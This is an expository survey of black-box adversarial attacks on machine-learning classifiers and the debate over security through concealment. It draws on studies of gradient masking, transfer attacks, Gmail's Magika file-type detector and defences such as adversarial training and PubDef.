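# Black-box adversarial attacks on classifiers defended by concealment

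## What a hidden classifier conceals and what it still gives away

In a black-box adversarial attack, someone who cannot see a machine-learning classifier's code or parameters changes an input slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Common targets include spam filters, malware detectors, face-recognition checks and the filters that social media companies run on uploads. Outsiders can send inputs to these systems, but the operators rely on keeping the code and parameters secret for part of their security. A concealment defence protects a classifier only as long as the attacker does not know the model, its outputs or the defence itself. Security engineers call this practice security through obscurity.

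*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial attacks on classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. About a decade later, Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks for image recognition can be fooled in a similar way by changes people cannot see.

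The usual terms for attacks describe how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and can often only send inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and may know a network's architecture but not its parameters.

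### Scores, boundaries and perturbations

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and computes a score for each class. It outputs the class with the highest score as the label. Many services also return the scores, usually rescaled into confidences between 0 and 1. A query consists of sending one input and receiving one answer.

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. An image with scores of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for fox has a margin of 0.45. If someone alters the image until dog overtakes cat, cat's margin over dog becomes negative and the label changes to dog. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the top score.

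The gradient of a score lists, for each number in the input, how fast the score rises as that number rises. An attacker lowers the score fastest by moving the input against the gradient. Calculating the gradient exactly requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which is the main reason hiding the weights looks like protection.

A perturbation is the change that the attacker makes to the input, and the perturbation budget is the largest size allowed. Researchers mostly measure size in one of two ways. The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the original input and the changed one, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the example of turning one greyscale pixel from full on to full off, which has size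 1 by either measure on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each also has an L2 size of 1, because the root of 100 × 0.01 is 1, but its L-infinity size is only 0.1. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 would permit that change, and would also permit changing every pixel in the picture by 0.1.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) defines an adversarial example for a clean input x₀ as an input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x₀), where f gives the label and ε is the perturbation budget. The attacker tries to find such an x with a limited number of queries. In an untargeted attack any wrong label counts as success, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand.

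### A classifier with two inputs

A classifier small enough to work through by hand takes a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and computes the hidden score

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10.

Consider a classifier that computes the score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 and returns class A when s is positive and class B when s is negative. Two classes need only one score, so s serves as the margin of A over B. The input (3, 2) has score 9 + 8 − 10 = 7, so its label is A. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, and the gradient of s is (3, 4) everywhere, with length √(9 + 16) = 5.

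*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary of a linear classifier like this one. It points directly opposite the gradient, and its length is the score divided by the gradient's length, here 7/5 = 1.4. The perturbation is −(7/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.84, −1.12), which moves the input to (2.16, 0.88) on the boundary. A slightly larger step in the same direction changes the label to B. The L-infinity distance is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, 7/(3 + 4) = 1. Lowering both numbers by 1 gives (2, 1), which is also on the boundary. With a budget of 1.2, an attacker can therefore change the label of (3, 2) under L-infinity but not under L2.

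Anyone who knows the numbers 3, 4 and −10 can find the boundary point (2.16, 0.88) without a single query. A user who receives scores learns from one query that s is 7, while one who receives only labels learns just that the label is "A", which is also the label at (30, 20), far from the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extended the method to real networks by treating the network as linear around the current input, taking the step that the formula gives, and repeating until the label changed. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the average perturbation they found had about 0.2% of the L2 length of the image, compared with 39% for the toy classifier at (3, 2). Hiding the weights makes these errors harder to find but doesn't change how close they are to ordinary images.

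### What an operator can hide

A company that serves a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines, so outsiders cannot calculate exact gradients. They can still query the model on any input, one at a time. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) describes a case where attackers can make unlimited queries because the model runs on their own hardware, inside a secure enclave (a protected part of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted). Outsiders can also obtain other models for the same task, by downloading them or by training a substitute on the hidden model's answers.

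The architecture is harder to keep secret, at least when it is a common one. *FBI* (2022) showed that an outsider could identify many networks with fewer than three queries, using ordinary, unaltered inputs, if the operator had picked the model from a set the outsider already knew. When the exact variant remained unclear, the outsider could still infer the model's family and the kind of modification. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) trained a second model on sequences of queries and answers from many networks. This model could predict a hidden network's architecture, the optimisation algorithm used to train it and the dataset, even when each answer was a single label. Knowing the architecture family then made attacks more effective against ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into a thousand classes. An operator therefore gains little by not naming a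 well-known public network, but more by concealing an unusual design of its own.

The training files can be kept private, but Biggio and Roli point out that even the attackers they class as "zero-knowledge" know something about the data. Every user knows what the classifier is for, and so knows roughly what it learned from. For example, a network that tells animals apart learned from pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which features matter. Adding code that never runs won't affect a malware detector that analyzes what a program does when it runs. With images, the attacker already knows that the features are the pixels.

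Recent papers assume that outsiders have even more resources. The attacker in *GuidedRay* (2026) sees only labels but has at least one correctly classified image from the class that the altered image should be mistaken for. The investigator in *Label Forensics* (2025) also sees only labels, in this case from a hidden text classifier, but has a hierarchy of English words, a collection of harmful sentences, and an open language model to write test sentences. The operator does not supply these resources and cannot take them away.

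An operator can also hide that a defence exists, or which one it is. The standard terms mean something different here. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a "black-box" attacker does not know that there is a defence but may have the gradients of the classifier behind it. A "grey-box" attacker can run the defence but cannot calculate gradients through it. Good results against such a "black-box" attacker show that the defence works while its existence is secret, but they do not show whether hiding the model would protect it.

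Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much such ignorance hinders an attacker. They placed an ordinary preprocessing step, such as resizing or compression, in front of an image classifier. A standard label-only attack found perturbations with an average L2 size of 3.7 on the bare model and 28.5 with the unknown step in place. Preprocessing erased many of the attack's small changes, so the queries that tested them gave the attacker no information.

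An attacker can identify a hidden preprocessing step from labels alone. The attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two images that get different labels even though they differ in only one pixel, by the smallest possible amount. These images are so close to the decision boundary that almost any disturbance changes one of the labels. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and alters both images in ways that would not change that preprocessor's output. The labels stay the same if the guess is right, but at least one will probably change if it is wrong. In tests on models hosted by Hugging Face, a public model repository, this took an average of 49 queries for common resizing settings, 70 for JPEG compression, and 632 when any resizing between 200 and 800 pixels was possible.

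When the preprocessing step was simple resizing, knowing it restored the attack almost completely. The average perturbation fell from 16.5 to 3.7, compared with 3.6 without a preprocessor. For one form of neural-network compression, it fell only from 25.1 to 15.8. The method also has to guess the preprocessor from a list of candidates, which would not include an unpublished defence.

Confidence scores are the easiest output to withhold. The operator can return all of them, a few, altered ones or none. The label is harder to withhold because it is usually the product. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) gives the examples of a social media content filter and a phone's authentication mechanism, where the user can see whether the post appears or the phone unlocks. Altered scores are the subject of current research. For instance, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query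 Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a wrapper that changes the returned probabilities without changing the classifier. Fu and colleagues state that their own defence of this type keeps every label, and therefore the decision boundary, so it makes no difference to an attacker who ignores scores.

Some defences make random choices at run time, for example by adding noise to the input before classification. An attacker cannot predict the next random draw but can get a new one by submitting the image again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability p, the chance that it does so on all of N submissions is p^N. At p = 0.99 and N = 100, that chance is about 37%. If the noise were fixed, the classifier would give the same answer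 to that image every time, so resubmitting it would not help the attacker.

In tests on randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, the random version was less robust to repeated attempts than the fixed one at every number of copies tested. The argument against randomness assumes that an attacker can easily make many attempts and needs only one to succeed. This fits a spammer better than a thief trying to get into a phone that locks after a few failures. Noise does interfere with attacks that compare one answer with the next. Sitawarin and colleagues cite findings that small amounts of noise impeded all the label-only attacks of the time.

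### What the attacker brings

Whether hiding any of these things helps depends on the attacker's own resources. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them along four dimensions:

- Query access. Either the attacker can query the model before sending the final input, or there is no such chance, as when a malware author has no way to try out the victim's detector. Prices, rate limits and the fear of raising suspicion restrict queries in practice.
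- Detail of feedback. The service returns only the label, the scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes. A single score for the top class already tells the attacker more than the bare label.
- Quality of the attacker's data. The data may come from the same distribution as the model's training data, overlap with it in part, or have nothing in common with it.
- Quantity of the attacker's data. What counts is whether there is enough to train a useful model.

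Pretrained models make the last two dimensions harder to separate, because an attacker who downloads a network trained on data like the target's benefits from that data without possessing any of it.

The survey also found large gaps in the research. Only one earlier attack was designed for services that return the top few scores, although commercial services commonly do this. Suya and colleagues built a stronger one, but even with the top score and up to 100,000 queries, it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only labels. An attacker who sees the score can always ignore it and run the label-only attack, so the result reflects how little work had gone into attacks that use top scores. They also found no attacks for the attacker they consider most realistic, who has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's. A low success rate in a published test can therefore mean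 that the hidden information matters, or that few people have tried to do without it.

### Three families of attack

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute model and then sends the altered input to the hidden one. This can work without any earlier queries to the hidden model, and its success depends on how closely the two models' decision boundaries agree.

In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the hidden model and uses the returned confidence scores to choose the next change to the input. The scores show whether a change lowered the margin even when the label stays the same.

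In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class and so learns about the model mainly near the decision boundary, where small changes to the input alter that class. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued for studying these attacks because most real systems reveal neither their internals nor their scores.

Researchers and operators disagree about how far to rely on concealment against these attacks. Some hold that nobody should rely on it and that a defence must withstand an attacker who knows how it works. This view follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should stay secure when everything except its key is public. Others think concealment is a useful part of a defence because it makes an attack harder, even if it cannot rule one out. Still others would publish the model and the defence and keep only a small key secret.

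## The case against relying on concealment

### From ciphers to classifiers

Auguste Kerckhoffs published his principle in 1883 as one of six rules for military ciphers. He wrote that the enemy should be able to steal the system "without causing trouble". Everyone who uses a cipher has to know its design, so an army that relies on a secret design must replace the whole system if the enemy learns it. A key is short, and two correspondents can change it whenever they like. Claude Shannon later restated the rule as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used."

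Security engineers now apply the rule to computer systems in general. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a design can make flaws harder to find, because an attacker first has to work out how the system functions, but they object to making secrecy the main protection. A company that relies mainly on secrecy can easily overestimate its security, and loses the help of outsiders who would have found and reported flaws.

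Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, modeled mathematically how concealment can lose a system the help of well-meaning hackers. Hackers in the model choose which system to examine. Well-meaning hackers report flaws so that the owner can fix them, while malicious ones exploit or sell them. Both groups are equally skilled, but malicious hackers usually gain more from a discovery. Examining a closed system has a cost, while examining an open one is free. If a flaw is worth 1 to a well-meaning hacker and 10 to a malicious one, and studying the closed system costs 2, only the malicious hacker has a reason to study it. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, malicious ones are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. This holds in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no hacker would gain by switching targets.

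The proof requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free. It also concerns flaws that an owner can fix once they are reported, which fits ordinary software better than classifiers. An operator who learns of one altered image that fools a classifier can block it, but many similar images will still work.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, applies Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers. It advises designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the attacker can only query the model. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse doesn't follow. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against attackers who are unaware of the defence. Carlini and a co-author ran such a test in 2017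 to show that some defences failed even against unaware attackers, and the guide asks researchers to stop citing that work to justify testing only against them.

The guide allows an operator to keep a small secret if the operator can replace it easily and attackers cannot extract it with queries. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

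A classifier's weights also fit these conditions poorly. Training a new model is expensive, and Carlini and colleagues note that a perturbation computed on one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training data, so a retrained classifier may make many of the same errors.

Biggio and Roli distinguish security by obscurity from security by design, which assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system. Their examples of obscurity are collecting training data at varying times and places, using classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer, denying access to the classifier or its data, and randomising the output. They don't dismiss all of these, and they leave open how much random outputs hinder an attacker training a substitute model.

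A classifier can seem strong because the attack used to test it was weak. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, or one in 4,000. They suspected that the detector's complicated nonlinear formula was too hard to invert, but their attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. Biggio and colleagues then evaded nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient of the classifier's score, even when they used a substitute classifier trained on other data. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

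### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave a formal definition of the gap between a classifier's real weakness and the weakness that a test finds. Let m be the classifier, x an input, y its correct label and ε the perturbation budget. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E stands for the average over inputs. The true adversarial risk is

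L = E[ max ℓ(m(x′), y) ], where the maximum covers every x′ within ε of x.

This is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the worst permitted change. An actual attack f produces one altered input f(x) for each x, and the risk measured with that attack is

L̂(f) = E[ ℓ(m(f(x)), y) ].

Accuracy under attack is 1 − L̂(f). No attack can do more damage than the worst permitted change, so L̂(f) is never larger than L. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's obscurity to the attack:

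Obscurity(f) = L − L̂(f).

The two-number classifier from the previous section, with score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, has a score of 7 at the input (3, 2). Suppose the attacker may change each number by up to 1.2, but the attack changes only one number at a time. Lowering x₁ to 1.8 gives a score of 3.4, and lowering x₂ to 0.8 gives 2.2. Both scores are positive, so the label stays A and the attack fails. Lowering both numbers together gives −1.4 and changes the label to B. For this input, L is 1 and L̂ is 0, so the obscurity to the one-number attack is 1, the largest possible value.

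Even if an operator publishes every weight, the classifier is still obscured in this sense to an attack that handles it badly. Hiding the weights doesn't change L, which depends only on the classifier, the inputs and the budget, but it can lower L̂ by forcing attackers to use weaker methods.

A failed attack can't show that a classifier has no errors within the budget, because nobody can check every permitted change. It therefore puts no upper limit on L, although a successful attack proves that L is at least a certain size. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so an attacker who may move each number up or down by as much as 8 brightness levels has up to 17^3072 possible images to choose from. Random testing does little to help. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases, where a million trials have just under a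 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some efficient attack finds nearly all of its errors. They give three reasons for wanting such models:

- Researchers can't otherwise tell whether a good test result reflects a strong defence or a weak attack.
- Operators need to know before deployment whether a model has rare but catastrophic failures.
- Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs, needs a quick way to find new perturbations at every step.

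A transparent model can still be robust, since an efficient attack finds few errors if few exist.

### Five defences under stronger attacks

Uesato and colleagues then retested five published defences. They suspected that four of them had concealed weaknesses from the attacks used in the original tests. The fifth was adversarial training, where they expected no such problem.

They used two main attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps along the exact gradient, moving the input back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. SPSA instead estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores for many slightly altered inputs. The table gives accuracy under attack. The earlier figures come from their own reruns of the original kind of test, so these figures differ slightly from those first published.

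| Defence | How it works | Earlier attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | A second network cleans the image before classification | 75% | PGD through both networks, with full access | 0% |
| Random resizing | The system resizes and pads each image at random | 36% | Gradient steps averaged over the random choices, with full access | Below 1% |
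| PixelDefend | The system shifts each image towards what a generative model rates as likely | 75% | SPSA, using scores | Below 10% |
| JPEG compression | The system compresses each image before classification | 15% | SPSA, using scores | 0% |
| Adversarial training | The model learns from perturbed images | 47% | SPSA, using scores | Still 47%, since SPSA alone left 51% |

The tests of PixelDefend and adversarial training used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The tests of the other three defenses used ImageNet and allowed changes of up to 2 levels.

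The denoiser had won a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defence they faced. For their "white-box" test, its inventors computed perturbations using the classifier alone, then passed the perturbed inputs through the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues instead treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and calculated gradients through both.

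A detector that flags images a generative model rates as unlikely failed in a similar way. It caught 99.7% of the perturbed images from an attacker who did not know about it, and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images. When the attacker searched for images that would both fool the classifier and receive a high likelihood from the generative model, the detector caught none.

The attacks on the denoiser and random resizing prove that the defended classifiers make errors on slightly altered images, but an attacker without the weights could not have run them. SPSA works without gradients, but it needs a great many precise scores. Uesato and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds with 8,192 samples each, so a single image could take more than 800,000 evaluations, although many attacks finished in fewer than ten rounds. PixelDefend was so slow to run that they tested it on only 100 images. An operator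 could have stopped this version of SPSA by limiting queries or withholding scores.

Adversarial training passed the check. Only 0.2% of the images withstood PGD but not SPSA, so PGD's reliance on gradients had probably not caused it to miss many errors. Even so, the model misclassified more than half of the images under PGD.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients absent or misleading without removing the perturbations that fool it. For example, if the programmer of the two-number classifier replaces its score with +1 for class A and −1 for class B, the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in, but the boundary point (2.16, 0.88) stays where it was.

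In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences whose design leaves attackers without useful gradients. They called this obfuscated gradients, to distinguish it from cases where a model learns misleading gradients during training. They found three kinds and developed attacks that overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step without a usable slope, or because of numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same, so the calculated gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoder to get the classifier's output, but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. Their attack reduced the encoded classifier's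 accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, compared with 50% under the inventors' own attack. For defences that only clean up an image, the approximation can be as crude as treating the cleaning step as if it did nothing.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defense makes random choices at run time. A gradient for one random resizing may point the wrong way for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The inventors of random resizing had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out and cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an image as a success only if it fooled the classifier all ten times they tried it.

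Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in defences that run a long series of calculations. The gradient of the series is the product of the gradients of its steps. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, the result is about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size, and if each doubles it, the result is about 10¹⁵ times as large. An attacker cannot use either result to choose how to change the input. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching only inputs that the series would leave unchanged, or by replacing the series with a simpler approximation, as with shattered gradients. Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% using an approximation.

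They applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, another machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks completely defeated six of these, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, fooling it on 45% of attempts. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training and were as robust as claimed.

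Masking can even weaken a defence that would otherwise work. A classifier that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80% in its inventors' test but 30% under the new attack, well below the score for adversarial training alone. It had trained only on perturbations from the weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

These attackers knew everything except the outcomes of the random draws, so the results do not measure how well the defences would work behind a closed service. There is still reason to doubt that masking the gradient would help there. Carlini and colleagues point out that transfer attacks are particularly good at getting past masking because they never use the masked gradient. Thermometer encoding showed signs of this in its inventors' tests. The full-access attack left the adversarially trained version at 80% accuracy, while perturbations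 from another model, which required less knowledge of the target, reduced it to 67%.

### How testing has changed

The accuracies in these two studies are for defences from 2017 and 2018, and current defences face harder tests. Testers now look for signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Two signs are a black-box attack that beats a full-access one and a single gradient step that beats many small ones. Another is random guessing that finds perturbations a gradient attack misses. It is also a sign of masking if allowing larger perturbations does not make the attack more successful, or if an attack with no limit on perturbation size ever fails.

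Carlini and colleagues turned such signs into a checklist. They ask researchers to design an adaptive attack, meaning one aimed at the particular defence, and to try at least one attack that uses scores without gradients, one that uses only labels, and one developed on a substitute model. They also ask researchers to publish their code and trained models so that others can repeat the test. They warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

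*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) evaluated thirteen defences. For each one, the researchers read the original paper, formed hypotheses about why the defence might fail, and built an attack to test them. They recorded their steps in the order they took them so that others could learn the method.

Gradient-free attacks have since become a routine check for masked gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran the gradient-free attack SPSA alongside the gradient-based PGD on several kinds of classifier, including ones that compare an input with stored training examples. SPSA should be the weaker attack when gradients are sound, and it was in every case except a model with a Laplace kernel, which masked its gradients.

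*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the testing literature, describes two recent forms of the problem. Some newer defences clean images with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Kassis and colleagues found that software for testing these defences calculated the wrong gradients, and they supplied a corrected version. Adversarial training can have the problem too, since Li and colleagues traced inflated results for TRADES, a variant of it, to masking under certain training settings. According to the review, no single procedure yet covers fixed, randomised and multimodal systems.

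### Robustness and protection

These studies give good reason to think that concealment does not make a classifier robust. Whether it protects the operator is a separate question. Robustness depends on L, but the operator's losses depend on L̂ for the attacks that arrive, because only the perturbations that attackers actually find do harm. The guided denoiser had no robustness in the retest, yet it did well against more than 100 attacks from people who did not know it was there. Uesato and colleagues count it as progress against black-box attackers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also cautions that a failed test does not mean the underlying technique has no merit.

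Much of the disagreement is about the value of slowing an attacker down. Athalye and colleagues argue that if finding a perturbation takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, the first is no more robust. That is true, but a spammer who needs ten times as long for each message may give up or choose another target.

Opponents of concealment can argue that its protection is hard to measure and can disappear suddenly. An operator can test against known attacks, but someone may publish a better one, as happened with the PDF detectors. If the weights leaked, attackers could immediately run the full-access attack that reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 0%. These risks are a strong reason to measure a classifier's accuracy against attackers who have the weights, but not a reason to publish the weights, especially since adversarial training, the best alternative in both studies,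 still left the classifier wrong on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images.

There is also direct evidence that secrecy can help the defender. For *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine transfer attacks with 181 image classifiers, some of which had defences such as adversarial training. Attackers did better when their substitute and the target were either both defended or both undefended. Hiding whether a model has a defence can therefore lead an attacker to choose a less effective substitute.

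Concealing whether a classifier was defended helped undefended classifiers much more than defended ones. On CIFAR-10, choosing a defended substitute for an undefended target reduced the damage to accuracy by at least 49 percentage points on average. Choosing an undefended substitute for a defended target reduced it by at least 4.6 points. On ImageNet the figures were 25 and 1.7. Fenaux and colleagues also assume that the attacker chooses one kind of substitute, but an attacker who can submit two images could try one made with each kind.

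## The case for concealment as part of a defence

People who defend concealment mostly accept that it leaves a classifier's errors in place, but argue that it limits the attacks an operator will face. An operator who keeps the weights private, returns only labels and watches for suspicious queries rules out some attacks and slows others, with little effect on ordinary users. Adversarial training helps against attackers with full access, but it makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary ImageNet model with the most robust adversarially trained model of the same architecture. The ordinary model classified 80.4% of unaltered photographs correctly and the robust one 63.0%, so a company that switched to the robust model would nearly double its errors when nobody was attacking it.

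### What attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for signs that criminals use the attacks researchers study. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" found two of them, and "adversarial machine learning" found six.

They then examined a month of records from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 to human analysts because its classifications of them were uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that someone might have altered to mislead the detector. The tricks were simple. For example, 25 pages had the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo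 and 20 used cropping. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires a gradient.

This sample could have missed the most successful attacks. If a perturbation made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the page would not have gone to the analysts. It is also hard to tell from a finished page how its maker produced it. In the slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

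Attackers may also have avoided gradient attacks because they had no access to the detector's gradients. To learn how this detector classified a page, a phisher had to subscribe to the company's security product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. The lack of gradient attacks on hidden detectors may therefore be partly a result of hiding them, and it is weak evidence of what criminals would do with published weights.

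Facebook's defence against spam shows how much an operator can hide. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at its parent company Meta, a post has to get past four layers:

- The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, and blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time.
- The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
- The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from a normal user's, such as posting too fast.
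- The application layer examines the content itself, using the kind of deep network that research papers usually attack.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer of Facebook's defence was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the user, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait, and it may respond differently to the same post another time. A label-only attack needs the classifier's label after every query, but the spammer may never learn it.

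Some researchers make the same argument about other systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in computer traffic. Outsiders have neither the detectors' gradients nor an intended way to query them. They also can't change the features of the traffic independently, because many are linked. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little in this field to justify their drawbacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue called MITRE Atlas. It argues that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals, and that academics carried out others without malice, so it is unclear who would want to repeat those.

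Attackers can succeed without gradients. In a 2021 contest, security enthusiasts tried to get ten phishing pages past seven hidden detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned scores, and contestants could query them as often as they liked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The two people who needed 320 queries submitted their last entry on day 42, while one person working alone finished on day 12 with 608. An attack that uses few queries can therefore still take a lot of human work. Hiding the detectors didn't stop these teams, although an operator could have made the contest harder by withholding scores and limiting queries.

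Apruzzese and colleagues recommend choosing defences by cost. An operator estimates how likely an attack is, given what it would cost and earn the attacker, and how much damage it would do. If an attack has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. A robust model whose extra everyday mistakes cost $50,000 a year would lose more money than it saved. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, reasoned similarly when he asked why his firm should prioritise adversarial examples while so many more common attacks already got past detection. But the 1% estimate may depend on the model's weights staying secret, in which case the operator would have to revise it after a leak.

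Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, reply that "real attackers will compute gradients after all." They built label-only attacks that use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choice of queries by trial and error. The program computes gradients for its own settings, so it doesn't need the classifier's weights. They conclude that operators need defences that respond to suspicious queries, but that attackers who adapt will get past fixed ones. Their experiments on image classifiers show what attackers could do, but not how many criminals would make the effort.

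### Gmail's file-type classifier

Google published the weights of Magika, a neural network that Gmail relied on, which provided a test of how much secrecy helps protect a working system. Magika identifies the type of each attachment and helps choose a specialised malware scanner to check it, such as one for PDFs. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that Gmail was running the published version.

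The researchers used Magika's gradients to choose which bytes of a file to alter. By changing 13 bytes in places that didn't affect how the file worked, they made Magika misidentify 90% of files in tests on seven common types. With Gmail's permission, they sent an altered malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They had to remove the ".pdf" extension first, because Gmail seemed to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner.

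Nasr and colleagues then measured what Google would gain by retraining Magika and keeping the new weights secret. The attacker still knew the architecture and training method and could collect similar data. Changes of 10 bytes computed on a single substitute model fooled the secret model 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the real weights. An attacker who trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once succeeded almost as often as one with full access.

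Hiding which bytes Magika read similarly helped against an attacker with one substitute model, but attackers who trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading different bytes, raised their success rate above 90%. With concealment, an attack that had needed no training now needed a large collection of trained models.

Nasr and colleagues think this kind of obstacle is worth having. They want to make attacks hard enough that the classifier is no longer the weakest part of the system, even if it still makes errors. They measured the attacker's effort mainly by the number of bytes changed. They admit this measure is imperfect, since malware that works after a thousand changes is as dangerous as malware that works after ten. Google eventually deployed a version of Magika that scrambles its input with a secret key.

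### Training against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues started from the measures that operators already use, such as private weights, label-only answers and query limits, and asked which attacks get past them. None of these stops someone who downloads a public model for the same task, computes a perturbation on it and submits the altered image once. PubDef is a method for training a classifier to withstand that attack. It assumes that the attacker

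- has the weights of every public model for the task and can use any of them as a substitute,
- cannot train or fine-tune a model, for lack of data, skill or money, and
- can submit one or more altered inputs but cannot run an attack that relies on repeated queries.

The limit on queries fits a login check or a malware detector that catches the attacker after one failure.

Sitawarin and colleagues describe the contest as a game. The attacker chooses one of *s* public models and one of *a* attack algorithms, which gives *s* × *a* strategies. The operator's payoff is the accuracy under attack, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of that accuracy.

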